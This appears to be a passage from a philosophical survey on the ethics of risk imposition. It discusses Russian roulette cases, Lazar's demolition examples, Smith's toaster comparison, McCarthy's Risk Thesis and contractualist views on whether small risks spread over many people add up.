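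This argument works only if earlier causes settle which ball comes out. If the draw were irreducibly chancy, nobody could predict it from its causes. Rowe assumes that there can be objective chances even in a world where causes settle everything, and says that Finkelstein, Oberdiek and Placani assume this too. So the argument has force against them, but a defender of the Harm View could resist it by rejecting the assumption.

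The roulette case gives some support to Rowe. As with the roofer's slate, the objective chance of the sleeper's death may have been zero, because the bullet's position was fixed once the cylinder stopped, but nobody thinks better of the man for that.

Rowe grants that Beth might affront Adam's dignity by acting as if she may arbitrarily take his life into her hands. But she would be acting this way even if the gun held a blank. So if the affront harms Adam, an objective risk to him cannot explain the harm.

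### Harm, wrong and status

Even if the Harm View failed, the sleeper would still have a complaint, because she can be wronged or treated contrary to her status without being harmed. Harming someone means setting back her interests, at least the core ones if Perry is right. Wronging her means acting against a claim of hers without sufficient justification. Treating her contrary to her status means doing something to her that her standing as a person rules out.

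Harming someone and wronging him can each happen without the other. On Perry's view, a rescuer who has to break a man's arm to save his life harms him but does not wrong him, because the rescuer has a justification. Perry also imagines a woman who promises a man that she will do a pirouette at a certain time and then fails to do it. If he was not relying on the promise and never finds out, he suffers no harm, but she has still violated his right. She has hardly denied his standing as a person, so wronging someone need not involve treating him contrary to his status.

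Perry thinks a person can have a right against exposure to risk even if the exposure does no harm, because protecting people from risks generally helps protect them from injuries. If the sleeper has such a right, the shooter wronged her. Kamm's argument from inviolability doesn't require harm either, because it concerns what others may do to a person, not what happens to her. If the sleeper's status rules out exposing her to a one-in-six chance of death for fun, the shooter violated that status when he pulled the trigger, even though the chamber was empty. Rowe's argument doesn't refute this claim, because it shows at most that he did not set back her interests.

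Kamm's account assumes less than Placani's here, because Kamm can say that the sleeper woke up with the same status she had when she went to bed. Placani insists that others can damage or diminish a person's dignity, because otherwise dignity would not need protection and exposing someone to a risk could not set it back.

But this does not yet show that her status rules out exposure to risk. Placani holds that we owe it to people not to expose them to risks because doing so is disrespectful. Bowen argues that it is disrespectful because we owe it to them not to do it, so the disrespect can't explain why we owe it. A similar objection applies to Kamm's argument, since anyone who says that the shooter treated the woman contrary to her status already assumes that her status protects her from what he did.

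Quinn's idea that each person should have the main say over her own body and mind may provide some independent support. A man who plays Russian roulette on a woman makes a decision about her life that was not his to make, whether or not the revolver fires. If it does not fire, one could object that he did nothing to her body, since nothing touched it. Still, it would be strange if her authority over her life ruled out his shooting her but allowed him to gamble on shooting her.

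### The sleeper's complaint and the murder victim's

Placani writes that for the victim of an attempted murder, what matters is that someone "had the audacity to try to kill them and could have succeeded". This combines two complaints, one about the attacker's attitude and one about the danger.

The sleeper's complaint is about what her housemate did as well as his attitude. If he had resolved to play roulette on her and then dozed off in his own room, she might be horrified to learn of it, but he would not yet have done anything to her. Placani agrees that thoughts alone cannot violate anyone's dignity. The sleeper would have much the same complaint if he had pulled the trigger without malice, to win a small bet, hoping the chamber was empty. Smith thinks that being willing to impose such a risk for a trivial gain is little better than wanting to impose it.

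Bowen suggests that people have rights against others putting them in danger, in the sense that they could easily have come to harm. He illustrates this with an image from the philosopher Timothy Williamson, who compares a ball resting in a hole with one perched on the point of a cone. Neither has fallen, but the second could easily have done so. For the sleeper to have such a right, the shooter's act must leave her worse off in at least one close possible world, meaning a way things could easily have gone, and her loss there must be serious enough to put him under a duty. She dies in the close world where there is a bullet under the hammer, so on this account she has a complaint about her own situation, even though the shooter did not harm her.

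But suppose the revolver was a stage prop and the only ammunition in the house was blanks, which the man had every reason to think were live. There may then be no close world in which she dies, so under Bowen's condition she would have no right against what he did. She would still have a serious complaint, because as far as he could tell he was gambling with her life. This complaint is about how he acted on the evidence he had and does not require her to have been in any real danger. She has the same complaint in the original case.

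If the gun had fired, she could have made both complaints, and she would also have lost her life, which is by far the most serious of the three. But as Scheffler's puzzle showed, the loss of life can't by itself explain the constraint against killing. Kamm's explanation is that the killer does what the victim's status rules out. If that status also rules out gambling with a person's life, the sleeper and a murder victim share the complaint on which the constraint rests, although the murder victim has lost far more.

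A defender of a narrower view could say that the woman's status rules out only killing her, and that the roulette player showed he was willing to violate that status but didn't violate it. An agent who is certain to kill, as the woman on the bridge would be if she pushed the man, both shows this willingness and violates the victim's status, so such cases can't settle which view is correct. Smith's signs don't settle it either, because a bystander has to use force before anyone knows whether the gun will fire, and whether the shooter deserves less punishment because it didn't fire is a question about moral luck.

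An objection to the narrower view is that the shooter could choose only whether to pull the trigger, not whether he would kill her. If a person's status consists in what others may and may not do to her, it should apply to the choices they actually face. The Jotwell review attributes to Thomson the view that the facts as they turn out determine a person's moral duty. On that view, if the woman's status imposes only a duty not to kill her, a man who happens to fire an empty chamber has done nothing her status forbids, however good his reasons for thinking it might be loaded. This is hard to believe of a man who has just loaded the gun himself.

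## Demolitions, revolvers and toasters: whether disrespect grows with the odds

A demolition worker, Allie, is about to blow up a building to clear a site. Her colleagues have checked it, there is no noise or movement inside, and she puts the probability that anyone is there at 0.01. She presses the plunger and kills Bruce, who was stuck inside through no fault of his own. In a second version, Allie hears a voice from the building. It could be a television, but she puts the probability that someone is inside at 0.8. She goes ahead anyway and kills Bruce.

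Lazar (2017), in *Risky Killing*, uses these cases to argue that, other things equal, killing an innocent person is objectively worse the higher the probability, when the agent acted, that the act would kill an innocent person. Allie's own estimate of the danger is one of the facts that count. By "worse" he means only that there is a weightier moral reason against the act, which something else might still outweigh. Most philosophers would find it natural to disagree. They would say that Allie is more to blame in the second version, or that only then did she act wrongly given what she believed, but that in light of all the facts, what she did to Bruce was equally bad both times.

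The sleeper in the roulette case had a complaint even though the gun didn't fire. Lazar thinks that this kind of complaint remains when the harm happens, and makes the killing more serious. He also offers a way to measure it. If the measure works, we could use it to work out how much of the objection to killing also applies to an act that only might kill.

### What pressing the plunger reveals

Lazar's first argument is about respect. Let B be the value that Allie places on the commercial benefit of the demolition, which she is sure to get, and let V be the value she places on not killing an innocent person. If the probability of killing someone is p, going ahead shows that B is at least p times V.

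At a probability of 0.8, B is at least 0.8V, so she values avoiding a death (V) at no more than 1.25 times the profits from the job (B). At 0.01, the limit is 100 times the profits. Lazar allows that even this may be disrespectful, but it is clearly better. He concludes that the disrespect grows roughly in proportion to the probability, or at least always increases with it.

These figures are only upper limits, because Allie might care nothing for strangers and press the plunger in both versions. Lazar considers a variant in which she believes the probability is 0.01 but would have gone ahead at 0.8. He treats her readiness to go ahead at 0.8 as a fact about her character, not her act, so Bruce's complaint covers only what her act committed her to. Regretting his death would not remove the disrespect, because indifference is disrespectful even without ill will.

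On this argument, the probability that matters is Allie's own estimate, provided it is sincere and sane. Suppose she hears a human cry in central London and honestly mistakes it for a bushbaby's call. Lazar thinks this mistake is very stupid but shows no more disrespect than her low estimate implies. Oberdiek judges risk by what a reasonable person would make of the evidence, so by that standard she would have imposed a large risk.

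The second argument is about security. Lazar takes from Philip Pettit the idea that people enjoy some goods only if they would keep certain benefits in other circumstances too. A friend who would drop you if you lost your money is not really a friend. Similarly, a person is secure only if she avoids wrongful harm without having to be lucky. By acting when the probability is 0.8, Allie shows that she is ready to go ahead in every scenario where it is 0.8 or lower. That covers many more scenarios than a readiness to act only at 0.01 or lower, so she makes Bruce's safety depend more on luck. Lazar treats this as a harm in addition to Bruce's death, so the argument is open to doubts about whether risk is a harm. The argument from respect avoids those doubts.

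The calculation about B and V has a limitation even when the agent is certain to kill. Lazar imagines that the building will collapse onto a school and kill scores of children unless Allie demolishes it at once. He thinks that she may then go ahead, but that she still disrespects Bruce and the children's lives merely outweigh this. By the calculation, she shows Bruce no disrespect at all. B is now the value of scores of lives, so going ahead at 0.8 shows only that she values one life at no more than 1.25 times that amount, as everyone should.

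The same would be true of the woman on the bridge if she pushed the man to save the five. Her act would show that she values his life at no more than five lives. If she would still disrespect him, as defenders of the constraint believe, the disrespect cannot consist in valuing his life too little.

### Blame, and killers who mean to kill

Some critics will say that Lazar's arguments are about how much to blame Allie, not how badly she wronged Bruce. Lazar replies with cases in which the degree of blame doesn't match the degree of wrong. In one, somebody drugs Allie against her will, the drug makes her reckless, and she presses the plunger at 0.8. Lazar thinks she is probably blameless but her act expresses as much disrespect as before. The claim about disrespect is doubtful, because the argument infers what she values from what she chooses, and the drug makes that inference unreliable.

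In his other case, Allie puts the probability that someone is in the building at 0.8, but it is empty and there was no chance that anyone would be inside. She is to blame, but she has wronged nobody. The case is more convincing as an example of how blame and wrongdoing differ. It does not show that a higher probability makes the wrong greater.

Philosophers also disagree about whether the odds matter when someone kills on purpose. Lazar imagines that Allie spins the cylinder of a thousand-chamber revolver and then shoots Bruce. He thinks Allie wrongs Bruce more gravely if she loaded 999 bullets than if she loaded one. In *Vulnerable and Defenceless*, Tadros (2018) argues that the odds of success normally make no difference when someone intends to kill. A man driving home to watch football can justify the drive partly by the low probability of hitting anyone, so the drive becomes harder to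 justify as that probability rises, but a sniper cannot justify his shot by the probability of missing, because he was trying not to miss. In *The Lesser Evil Dilemma for Sparing Civilians*, Benbaji (2018) agrees that a killer's inexperience does not make an intentional killing less wrongful.

Lazar's explanation for such judgements is that a malicious intention can make us hardly notice other considerations that still count. That is possible, but it is hard to tell a consideration we hardly notice from one that was never there, and Tadros has given a reason why the odds should not count.

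Tadros makes an exception for people who try to kill but have no wish to succeed. In his example, a boss threatens to harm a man unless he tries his hardest to kill someone. If the man is a poor shot, his attempt is easier to justify. Tadros would also keep Lazar's thesis for killings that are side effects. So his criticism does not apply to someone who plays Russian roulette for the thrill and hopes to hear a click. That player can cite the odds in his defence, and on both Tadros's and Lazar's views, a resulting killing should be less grave the less likely it was.

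### One bullet among 100,000 revolvers

Smith describes a version of roulette in which someone puts one bullet in one of 100,000 revolvers. A man picks a revolver at random, spins the cylinder, aims at his sleeping neighbour and pulls the trigger. If each revolver has six chambers, he has a 1 in 600,000 chance of killing her.

If disrespect is proportional to probability, he shows her 1/480,000 of the disrespect that Allie shows by acting at a probability of 0.8 for a benefit that matters as much to her as the game does to him. Suppose he gets as much pleasure from the game as from a slice of toast. By playing, he shows that he values her life at no more than 600,000 slices, enough for one a day for over 1,600 years. He could still value her life a good deal. Adding more revolvers raises this limit and reduces the disrespect that the act reveals.

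Smith compares this man with one who makes toast. Using a toaster could start a fire that kills the neighbour, though Smith thinks the odds are around one in billions. If they are one in a billion, about 167 million revolvers would give the roulette player the same odds. The benefit, harm and probability are then the same for both men, so the calculation gives the same result.

Yet the roulette player and the man making toast do not seem to be doing morally similar things. Smith thinks the roulette still has his three signs of a rights infringement, which concern force, punishment and pleasure, however many revolvers there are. Making toast has none of them. Smith is inclined to think even extreme force against the player might be warranted. If that means a bystander would be justified in killing him, it is hard to accept when the odds are a billion to one. But a bystander would surely be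 justified in knocking the gun out of his hand, but not in doing anything similar to a man making toast.

This comparison doesn't refute Lazar's thesis, which applies only when other things are equal. Smith agrees that roulette with many revolvers may be morally preferable to roulette with one. Playing roulette and making toast differ in many ways, so the thesis doesn't rank them. But Lazar also needs a way of telling how disrespectful an act is, and his calculation doesn't provide one, because two acts with the same B, V and p can differ greatly in the disrespect they show. He could say that disrespect always increases with the probability but does not fall towards zero as the probability does. He would then have to explain what makes an act disrespectful when the probability is tiny.

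He cannot say that the roulette player would have been willing to play with a single revolver, because he has already set aside what Allie would have done at worse odds. His argument from security doesn't help either as it stands, because it too depends on which probabilities an agent will accept, and these are the same for both men.

Lazar thinks that driving with due care shows no disrespect, because ordinary life is impossible without some risks to others and we would all consent to a fair distribution of them. The same presumably applies to making toast. But people who considered only the odds and the benefits would have no reason to accept toasters and reject billion-to-one roulette that gave its players as much pleasure as toast. If they would reject the roulette because it involves gambling with people's lives, their refusal depends on a moral difference that we still have to explain.

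Nozick suggested that activities like driving are a normal or important part of people's lives, whereas roulette is not. Smith replies that making toast would not become equivalent to roulette if few people owned toasters, and that low-odds roulette would not become acceptable if a society treated it as an important custom, like the ritual in Shirley Jackson's story "The Lottery".

Another difference is that anyone can work out the odds for the revolvers, while hardly anyone knows the odds for their own toaster. Burri (2022), in *Conceptualising morally permissible risk imposition without quantified individual risks*, argues that most everyday risks are like the toaster's in this respect. A man who walks a Pit Bull might find out how often dog walks in his country end in serious injury, but he can't quantify how his own dog and habits change the risk. If the permissibility of the walk depended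 on such a number, there would often be no fact about whether it was permissible, which Burri finds implausible.

Ignorance of the odds doesn't explain the difference between toast and roulette. A fire engineer who had calculated the exact risk from her toaster could still permissibly make toast. No numerical threshold could separate the two acts either, because any threshold low enough to rule out roulette with enough revolvers would also rule out making toast.

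### Whether making toast infringes a right

In *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, McCarthy (1997) accepts that both acts infringe a right. He defends his Risk Thesis, that people have a right that others not impose risks of harm on them. The thesis sets no lower limit on the size of the risk, so it implies that a man infringes his neighbour's right whenever he makes toast.

This would be absurd if rights were absolute, but McCarthy argues that they are not. Suppose you suddenly need a drug to save your life, and someone who is away on holiday has plenty of it. You may take what you need, but you will then owe the owner compensation. The best explanation is that you justifiably infringed her property right.

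The greater the burden on the right-holder, the more good it takes to justify an infringement. McCarthy's formula multiplies the harm by its probability, so the good required rises with either one. A little pleasure is enough to justify the risk of a country drive. Speeding needs a better reason, such as getting a critically injured person to hospital. In normal circumstances, nothing would justify exposing someone to high levels of radiation without her consent.

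If infringements call for compensation, the man with the toaster might seem to owe his neighbour a small payment every morning. McCarthy answers that the man can compensate her for the risk by being bound to pay for any harm that results. She loses nothing if there is no fire, and gets full compensation if there is one. This works well for damage to her kitchen but less well for the risk of death, since he can't compensate her once she is dead.

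Smith raises a different objection, that the Risk Thesis trivializes rights. If a man may infringe his neighbour's right because he would rather have toast than bread, the right counts for very little. We can agree that he may infringe a right by taking a drug to save his life and still deny that a small pleasure could justify an infringement. McCarthy suspects that discomfort with trivial infringements is left over from the belief that rights are absolute. He adds that people might not take small risks seriously enough, especially risks that fall on many people at once.

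Property rights give McCarthy's view some support. Someone who steps on the corner of a stranger's lawn to avoid a puddle probably infringes a right, and probably does nothing wrong. So trivial infringements aren't a decisive objection to the view. But the sliding scale, like Lazar's calculation, needs some further factor to distinguish making toast from low-odds Russian roulette.

### The toast offer

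McCarthy recognises the problem. In his version, he takes a drive every Sunday for pleasure and imposes a one-in-a-million risk of death on Jones, who lives near the road. He could get the same pleasure from playing roulette on Jones with a bullet in one of a million chambers. McCarthy suggests that people who find only the roulette impermissible are responding to the agent's intentions, since the player intends to impose the risk while the driver merely foresees it. If intentions do matter, McCarthy would count them alongside the size of the risk and the good that comes of it.

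This also gives him a reason to think that tiny risks infringe rights. Intending a bad outcome seems to matter most when that outcome infringes a right. If a one-in-a-million risk infringed no right, the player's intention to impose it would not make his act impermissible.

Smith replies with a counterexample. A man's toaster is broken, and someone offers him a slice of toast if he plays low-odds roulette on his neighbour. He doesn't want to put her at risk, and may even regret it, but he wants the toast and pulls the trigger. Smith thinks this is hardly better than playing in order to put her at risk.

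One might object that the man still intends the risk as a means of getting the toast. Smith isn't sure that he does, and argues that if he does, someone who uses a toaster must intend the risk too. But whether the cases are alike depends on what the third party is offering the toast for. If the offer holds only when at least one revolver is loaded, the man needs the risk to get his toast, whereas someone using a toaster doesn't need it to be dangerous.

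Smith's converse case avoids this difficulty. A man who doesn't want toast switches on his toaster solely to impose a tiny risk of death on his neighbour. He certainly intends the risk, and if she found out, she might well be disturbed by his malice. But if she broke his fingers to stop him, or even smashed the toaster, we would soon side with him. So malicious intent does not make switching on a toaster morally comparable to roulette, and McCarthy's proposal does not explain most of the difference between the two.

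### Improbable harm and abnormal harm

Smith's own explanation is that there are two kinds of risk, one that depends on how probable the harm is and one that depends on how abnormal it would be. A harm is abnormal to the extent that it would need a special explanation beyond the act itself.

If the roulette player shot his neighbour dead, nobody would need to ask how it could have happened. The bullet had to be in some chamber, and that one was as likely as any other. Similarly, any particular sequence of lottery numbers is very improbable, but it needs no special explanation when it comes up. If the neighbour died because a man made toast, people would want to know what had gone wrong, including whether the wiring was faulty, how the fire spread, and why the man had not put it out or raised the alarm.

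Smith makes this more precise by ranking possible worlds by how normal they are, with the most normal at rank zero. The abnormality of a harm, given an act, is the rank of the most normal worlds in which the act causes the harm minus the rank of the most normal worlds in which someone performs the act. In roulette the difference is zero, however many revolvers there are, because some of the most normal worlds in which the man plays are worlds in which he kills her. The most normal worlds in which a toaster kills the neighbour are many ranks further down.

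Smith proposes that people have a right against acts that could harm them even if nothing sufficiently abnormal happens. The roulette player infringes this right, but the man who makes toast does not. Smith wants to keep this notion of risk alongside the probabilistic one, since adding revolvers does make the neighbour safer in one sense.

Steigleder uses a related idea for a different purpose in his account of risk. He calls a harm expectable if it is a normal and common result of what someone does, so that its failure to occur would need explaining. The neighbour's death is not expectable, because an empty chamber would need no explanation. A shot would need no explanation either, which is why her death is a normal outcome on Smith's account.

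Smith admits he has not fully explained why people should have this kind of right. He suggests it may have to do with responsibility. If making toast leads to a death, the man is not fully responsible, because the death also depended on things outside his awareness and control, such as a gas leak. If the roulette player's gun goes off, he is fully responsible, no matter how unlikely it was.

The distinction could also help Lazar's argument about security. The neighbour of a man making toast is safe unless something goes wrong, whereas the roulette player's neighbour is safe only if she is lucky, since the gun can fire without anything going wrong. If we measure her dependence on luck by whether something must go wrong before she is harmed, and not by the probability the roulette player was prepared to accept, he makes her insecure at any odds. This also fits Quinn's idea about who should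 have the main say over a person's life, since it is much less natural to say of the man making toast than of the roulette player that he has taken a decision that belonged to his neighbour.

But Lazar's first case shows that abnormality can't be all that matters. Allie's colleagues had checked the building, and there was no sound from inside. If someone died in the demolition, people would want to know how he got in and why nobody had found him. His death may therefore count as abnormal, in which case Allie does not infringe the right Smith describes. Yet the probability of killing someone was 1 in 100, six thousand times higher than in roulette with 100,000 revolvers. If a firm demolished a hundred such buildings for small profits, it could expect to kill about one person.

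Smith allows for a second right, against acts that make harm highly probable, even if that harm would be abnormal. If a 1 in 100 chance counts as highly probable, Bruce could complain about the probability alone, while the roulette player's neighbour could complain whatever the odds.

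## Poisoning a pond or a river: separate persons and spread-out risk

Allie and the man who played roulette on his neighbour each endangered one person. Polluters and drug companies more often expose many people to a small risk each. Whether these risks add up to something serious depends on how one person's loss compares with another's, which is the subject of the separateness rationale for constraints.

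In *One-by-One*, Steuwer (2020) introduces the idea of separate persons with a family that could move to the city so that a child can have treatment for a painful disability. The treatment is arduous, and the child will lose her friends and the pleasures of the countryside. Her parents may move if her later gains outweigh her losses. Now suppose the family has a second child, who is not disabled, and the losses will fall on that child instead. Even if the gains and losses are as large as before, comparing totals no longer settles the matter, because one child gains and the other loses.

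In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick argued that a society cannot make a sacrifice for its own good as a person can. A society consists of individual people, and sacrificing one of them only uses him and benefits others. He gets no greater good in return, and "his is the only life he has", so Nozick concluded that nobody is entitled to force the sacrifice on him. Other animals have a point of view too, but persons can also form plans and a conception of a good life, and Nozick thought this ability could give their lives meaning.

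In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls made a related objection to utilitarianism, the form of consequentialism that tells people to maximise total welfare. A single person can reasonably accept a loss now for a larger gain later. Rawls thought utilitarians extend this principle to a whole society by imagining a spectator who identifies with everybody at once, so that one person's gains cancel another's losses as if both belonged to one life. He was looking for principles of justice for people who cooperate, not for a prohibition on killing.

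Steuwer finds two demands in Rawls's complaint. The first is that an argument for a moral principle must not treat different people as parts of one person. The second restricts what the principles themselves say, however they are justified. The nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick seems to have accepted only the first. He denied that a rational egoist, who gives up present happiness for future happiness, must for the same reason give up her own happiness for other people's, but he thought utilitarianism had other support. Defenders of a constraint need the second demand, because a constraint limits what agents may do.

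### Why separateness does not yield a constraint

Norcross (2009), in *Two dogmas of deontology*, argues that the charge that consequentialists ignore the separateness of persons combines two objections. The first is that harms to different people don't add up to a worse outcome, which he thinks is untenable. The second is that such sums shouldn't decide what people ought to do. He argues that this objection relies on distinctions whose moral importance almost all consequentialists deny, so it gives them no new reason to change their minds.

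Chappell's *Value Receptacles* argues that utilitarians need not treat people's interests as interchangeable means to a total. His *Separate people have independent value* (2025) goes further and argues that valuing each person separately requires adding up their welfare. His reason is that someone who cares about five people independently has a separate desire for each one's survival, and all five desires are frustrated if they die. On this view, anyone who thinks five deaths are no worse than one, because nobody suffers five times over, has stopped caring about the other four.

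Steuwer replies that separateness has to affect what people may do, not only how they feel about it. A curator who sacrifices a Monet to save five equally great Magrittes may rightly feel torn, but she owes the Monet nothing. People, unlike paintings, can make claims on one another, and Steuwer thinks a moral theory must take those claims into account in determining what is permissible.

Even if he is right, the claims do not establish a constraint. The man on the bridge has only one life, but so does each of the five people on the track, and none of them will get anything in return for losing it. His loss is equal to each of theirs. Separateness blocks the argument that the five deaths add up to one larger loss that outweighs his, but it gives the woman no reason to favour him over any one of them. The philosopher John Taurek, who rejected adding up losses, concluded only that people have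 no duty to save the greater number. To show that she must not push the man, a defender of the constraint has to add a claim about the difference between killing people and failing to save them. Steuwer adds such a claim, based on the agent's relation to her victims.

Nozick's complaint may also rule out too much. Derek Parfit, David Brink and others object that if nobody may impose a loss on a person without compensating him, then morality can never require even a small sacrifice for someone else. If the same rule applied to risk, a man would not be allowed to make toast, which carries a small risk of fire, unless his neighbour benefited.

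### The pond and the river

McCarthy describes a man who needs to get rid of a noxious chemical. Disposing of it safely would be rather expensive. If he dumps it in a pond, his neighbour Bloggs will face a one in 100,000 risk of death. If he pours it into a river, a million people will each face a one in a million risk of death.

Suppose the risks along the river are independent, so one person's death doesn't change anyone else's chances. The probability that everybody survives is then 0.999999 multiplied by itself a million times, which is about 37 percent. That leaves about a 63 percent chance of at least one death, a 26 percent chance of at least two, and an 8 percent chance of at least three. The expected number of deaths is one, compared with 0.00001 for the pond. Poisoning the river therefore causes 100,000 times as many expected deaths, although each person along it faces a tenth of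 the risk that Bloggs would face at the pond.

McCarthy thinks that if dumping the chemical in the pond is impermissible, then pouring it into the river for the same benefit is impermissible too. He explains this by saying that the rights of the million people somehow combine into a stronger objection. This requires each of them to have a right against a one in a million risk, as they do under his Risk Thesis. If people had rights only against higher risks, there would be no rights to combine. He grants that nobody has a clear theory of how rights combine, so he doesn't treat the example as decisive.

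Many defenders of the separateness of persons want to avoid combining small claims. In a case from T. M. Scanlon, a worker, Jones, is receiving agonising electric shocks in a television transmitter room, and the only way to rescue him is to interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Most people think that no number of disappointed viewers could justify leaving him there, because none of them has a complaint nearly as serious as his.

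But if we compare people one at a time in McCarthy's case as well, Bloggs's complaint against poisoning the pond is ten times as strong as anyone's complaint against poisoning the river. If the man had to do one or the other, he should apparently poison the river. If he could also pay for safe disposal, he might need to show only that the cost to him matters more than a one in a million risk to any one person. McCarthy thinks the pleasure of a Sunday drive is enough to justify a risk of that size, so saving a large sum of money might justify it too.

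### Who can complain about the river

Contractualists have debated this most fully. They follow Scanlon, who holds that an act is permissible only if people could justify it to each person it affects. In practice, they usually compare the strongest individual complaint on each side. Steuwer (2021) describes how they disagree about complaints against risk in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*.

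On the ex ante view, which Aaron James and Johann Frick defend, a complaint depends on a person's prospects when the agent acts. Everyone along the river has a complaint against death, discounted to a millionth of its full strength. Nobody has a stronger complaint, even though someone will probably die.

Steuwer reports an argument by Frick for this view. Suppose a vaccine protects a child from a nasty disease but carries a tiny risk of death, and the gamble is in her interest. It would be permissible to vaccinate her if she were the only child. Adding a second or third child in the same position doesn't change this, since the children's interests don't conflict. It would be strange if vaccinating them became wrong once there were so many children that one of them would almost certainly die.

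The man with the chemical can't use this argument. The people along the river get nothing from his dumping it, so the gamble is not in their interest, and any of them would refuse it. The ex ante view can still permit what he does, but only if his savings outweigh each person's complaint, discounted for the improbability of harm.

Michael Otsuka and Sophia Reibetanz defend different forms of the ex post view, on which what matters is how people actually fare. If the chemical kills a woman downstream, she loses her whole life, not a millionth of it, so she has a full complaint. Otsuka points out that she will be a real person, even though nobody can say beforehand who she is.

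But poisoning the river may kill nobody. Reibetanz would count a full complaint only where someone is certain to be harmed. Steuwer objects that a trivial change can remove the certainty. Suppose a coin toss will decide which of two people gets hurt. If the coin could land on its edge and spare them both, it is no longer certain that anyone will be hurt. Steuwer thinks an ex post theorist should instead consider whoever turns out worst off, and discount her complaint by the chance that even she will be unharmed. In the river case this chance is 37 percent, so her complaint would keep 63 percent of its strength. It would be about 63,000 times as strong as Bloggs's complaint against poisoning the pond.

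Steuwer's main objection is that this complaint does not belong to anyone. In one of his cases, every Californian will lose a little finger to polluted groundwater unless the authorities release a chemical that gives each resident an independent one in forty million risk of death. With forty million residents, the chance of at least one death is again 63 percent. In Santa Barbara County, which has about 450,000 residents, it is just over 1 percent. An ex post theorist might therefore have to say that the state must not release the chemical but each county may, if the counties are small enough. Every resident faces the same risk and gets the same benefit either way, so it is hard to see whom the state would wrong that the counties would not.

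### The luckless and the doomed

Steuwer holds a version of the ex ante view on which only objective risk reduces a complaint. His cases involve a comet and the population of California, but they can be adapted to the river. Suppose the chemical is harmless to everyone among the million except one person with a rare genetic trait, and nobody can find out who that is. If the man pours the chemical in, each person has a one in a million chance of dying as far as anyone knows, but the person with the trait is certain to die. Steuwer would say that she is doomed and that her complaint has its full strength.

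Now suppose nobody has the trait, and a truly random process will kill exactly one of the million. Before the man acts, it isn't settled who will die, so each person faces an objective risk of one in a million. Steuwer would call the eventual victim luckless. Her complaint was small when the man acted, because she was very likely to survive.

He reasons that a justification has to address a particular person. "The person with the trait" refers to the same woman whatever happens, so the man would have to justify his act to her, even if he doesn't know her name. But "whoever turns out to die" refers to different people depending on how things go, so when the man acts, there is no single person he could address in this way.

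Steuwer supports the distinction with a story about an Allied air base in the Second World War, though the writer who told it could not vouch for it. Pilots at the base had a one-in-four chance of surviving their missions. One proposal was to send half the pilots on one-way missions, with more bombs and too little fuel to return, while the rest stayed behind. This would have doubled the number of survivors, but the base rejected it. Steuwer thinks the plan would be no better if neither the pilots nor their commanders knew which planes were doomed.

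Steuwer argues that even if the laws of physics settle everything in advance, not all victims are doomed, because objective chance depends on the level of description. A person can choose to toss a coin but can't choose the exact force that would make it land heads, so the toss is a matter of chance at the level of human action. Once the coin has landed under someone's hand, the outcome is settled and people merely don't know it. He thinks most traffic deaths are a matter of chance, like the coin toss.

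Russian roulette raises a difficulty for the view. Once the cylinder has stopped, the bullet's position is fixed but unknown, like that of the coin under the hand. We can use Steuwer's distinction to decide how to treat a victim who we know exists but cannot identify. But unless we count the spin and the shot as a single chancy act, we can't use it to decide how strong a complaint is when we don't know whether there is a victim at all. A polluter who doesn't know whether anyone has the dangerous trait is in a similar position.

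### Ted and the New Yorkers

Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, rejects both standard views. To argue against the ex ante view, Francis imagines an indeterministic lottery that will pick 800 of eight million New Yorkers to die. An agent can save either those 800 or Ted, a Californian who will otherwise certainly die. Each New Yorker can complain only of a one in 10,000 risk of death. If a complaint that small doesn't count against Ted's certain death, the agent should save Ted and let 800 people die.

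In a more extreme version, there are a quintillion people on other planets, and a trillion of them will die unless the agent lets Ted lose his left hand. Each of the quintillion faces a one in a million risk, the same as each person along McCarthy's river. Francis thinks it would be absurd to save the hand.

Steuwer had already considered a milder case, in which a random process will kill ten of forty million people unless one man loses a leg. He accepts that saving the leg is permissible. He argues that describing the choice as ten lives against a leg assumes the ex post view, since nobody else had a complaint as strong as the man's when the agent chose. He compares saving the leg to respecting a constraint when doing so leads to a worse outcome, and he allows that enough deaths could override the man's complaint, as they could override a constraint.

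Francis answers that both descriptions are true. Millions of people face a small risk, and some of them will die. We can treat the deaths as important without assuming any theory. This seems right. The comparison with constraints is also less helpful when the agent creates the danger. A constraint forbids killing for the sake of a better outcome, whereas the ex ante view may let the man at the river do something he expects to kill someone, for the sake of his own savings.

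Frick accepts that complaints are not the whole of morality, and that the good of saving many people can outweigh the complaint of one. Francis replies that this does not solve the problem, because Frick must then explain when such benefits add up. His explanation must allow 800 deaths to outweigh one death without implying that enough headaches could too. If he could explain this, it is unclear why he would still need to appeal to complaints.

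Francis argues against the ex post view with the example of a lottery that has 100 million tickets. Ninety-nine million people have to take one ticket each, and anyone whose number comes up dies. An agent can either stop the lottery or prevent 99 million other people from each breaking a finger. An ex post theorist will say that the 99 percent chance of a death makes the broken fingers irrelevant, as they would be if one man held all 99 million tickets. But if only Bill has to enter, with a single ticket, the fingers do count, since it is permissible to drive someone with a broken finger to hospital even though this puts pedestrians at some risk.

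Bill's risk is the same whether he enters alone or with millions of others. Francis holds that respecting the separateness of persons requires assessing each claim by itself, so the strength of a person's claim can't depend on how many others have equally strong claims. If so, the fingers must still count when the others join Bill. Nobody in the lottery faces a 99 percent risk, so nobody can have a claim against such a risk.

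### Whether separateness protects people from small risks

Francis accepts partial aggregation, the view that many fairly serious harms can together outweigh a graver one, but trivial harms cannot, however many there are. On this view, a claim counts only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest opposing claim. Francis proposes that whether a claim against a risk of harm counts depends on how bad the harm would be, but that the claim's weight, and its power to stop other claims from counting, also depend on the harm's probability. A small risk of death therefore always counts against a certain death, but it can't stop a broken finger from counting.

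This supports McCarthy's judgement about the river without inventing a victim. Together, the million claims weigh as much as one claim against certain death, which far outweighs the man's savings. Bloggs's claim against poisoning the pond weighs a hundred-thousandth as much as a claim against certain death.

The million people would be less well protected if the savings went to a large number of customers. Francis accepts that enough trivial benefits can outweigh deaths that are spread out in this way, giving the example of in-flight entertainment systems. If air pollution is proportional to economic activity, making these systems causes between 100 and 330 deaths a year. It isn't obvious that airlines should stop buying them, but this would be much more plausible if the pollution killed several known people with a rare allergy.

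Steuwer objects to the idea that small risks of death always count. Suppose a rescuer can save only one of two people, and saving one of them requires an ambulance, which puts bystanders at a tiny risk. If the bystanders' claims count, the rescuer must save the other person. Steuwer finds this as implausible as letting a third person's sore throat decide which of the two should live. This is a problem for Francis's view, but a smaller one than letting a trillion people die to save Ted's hand.

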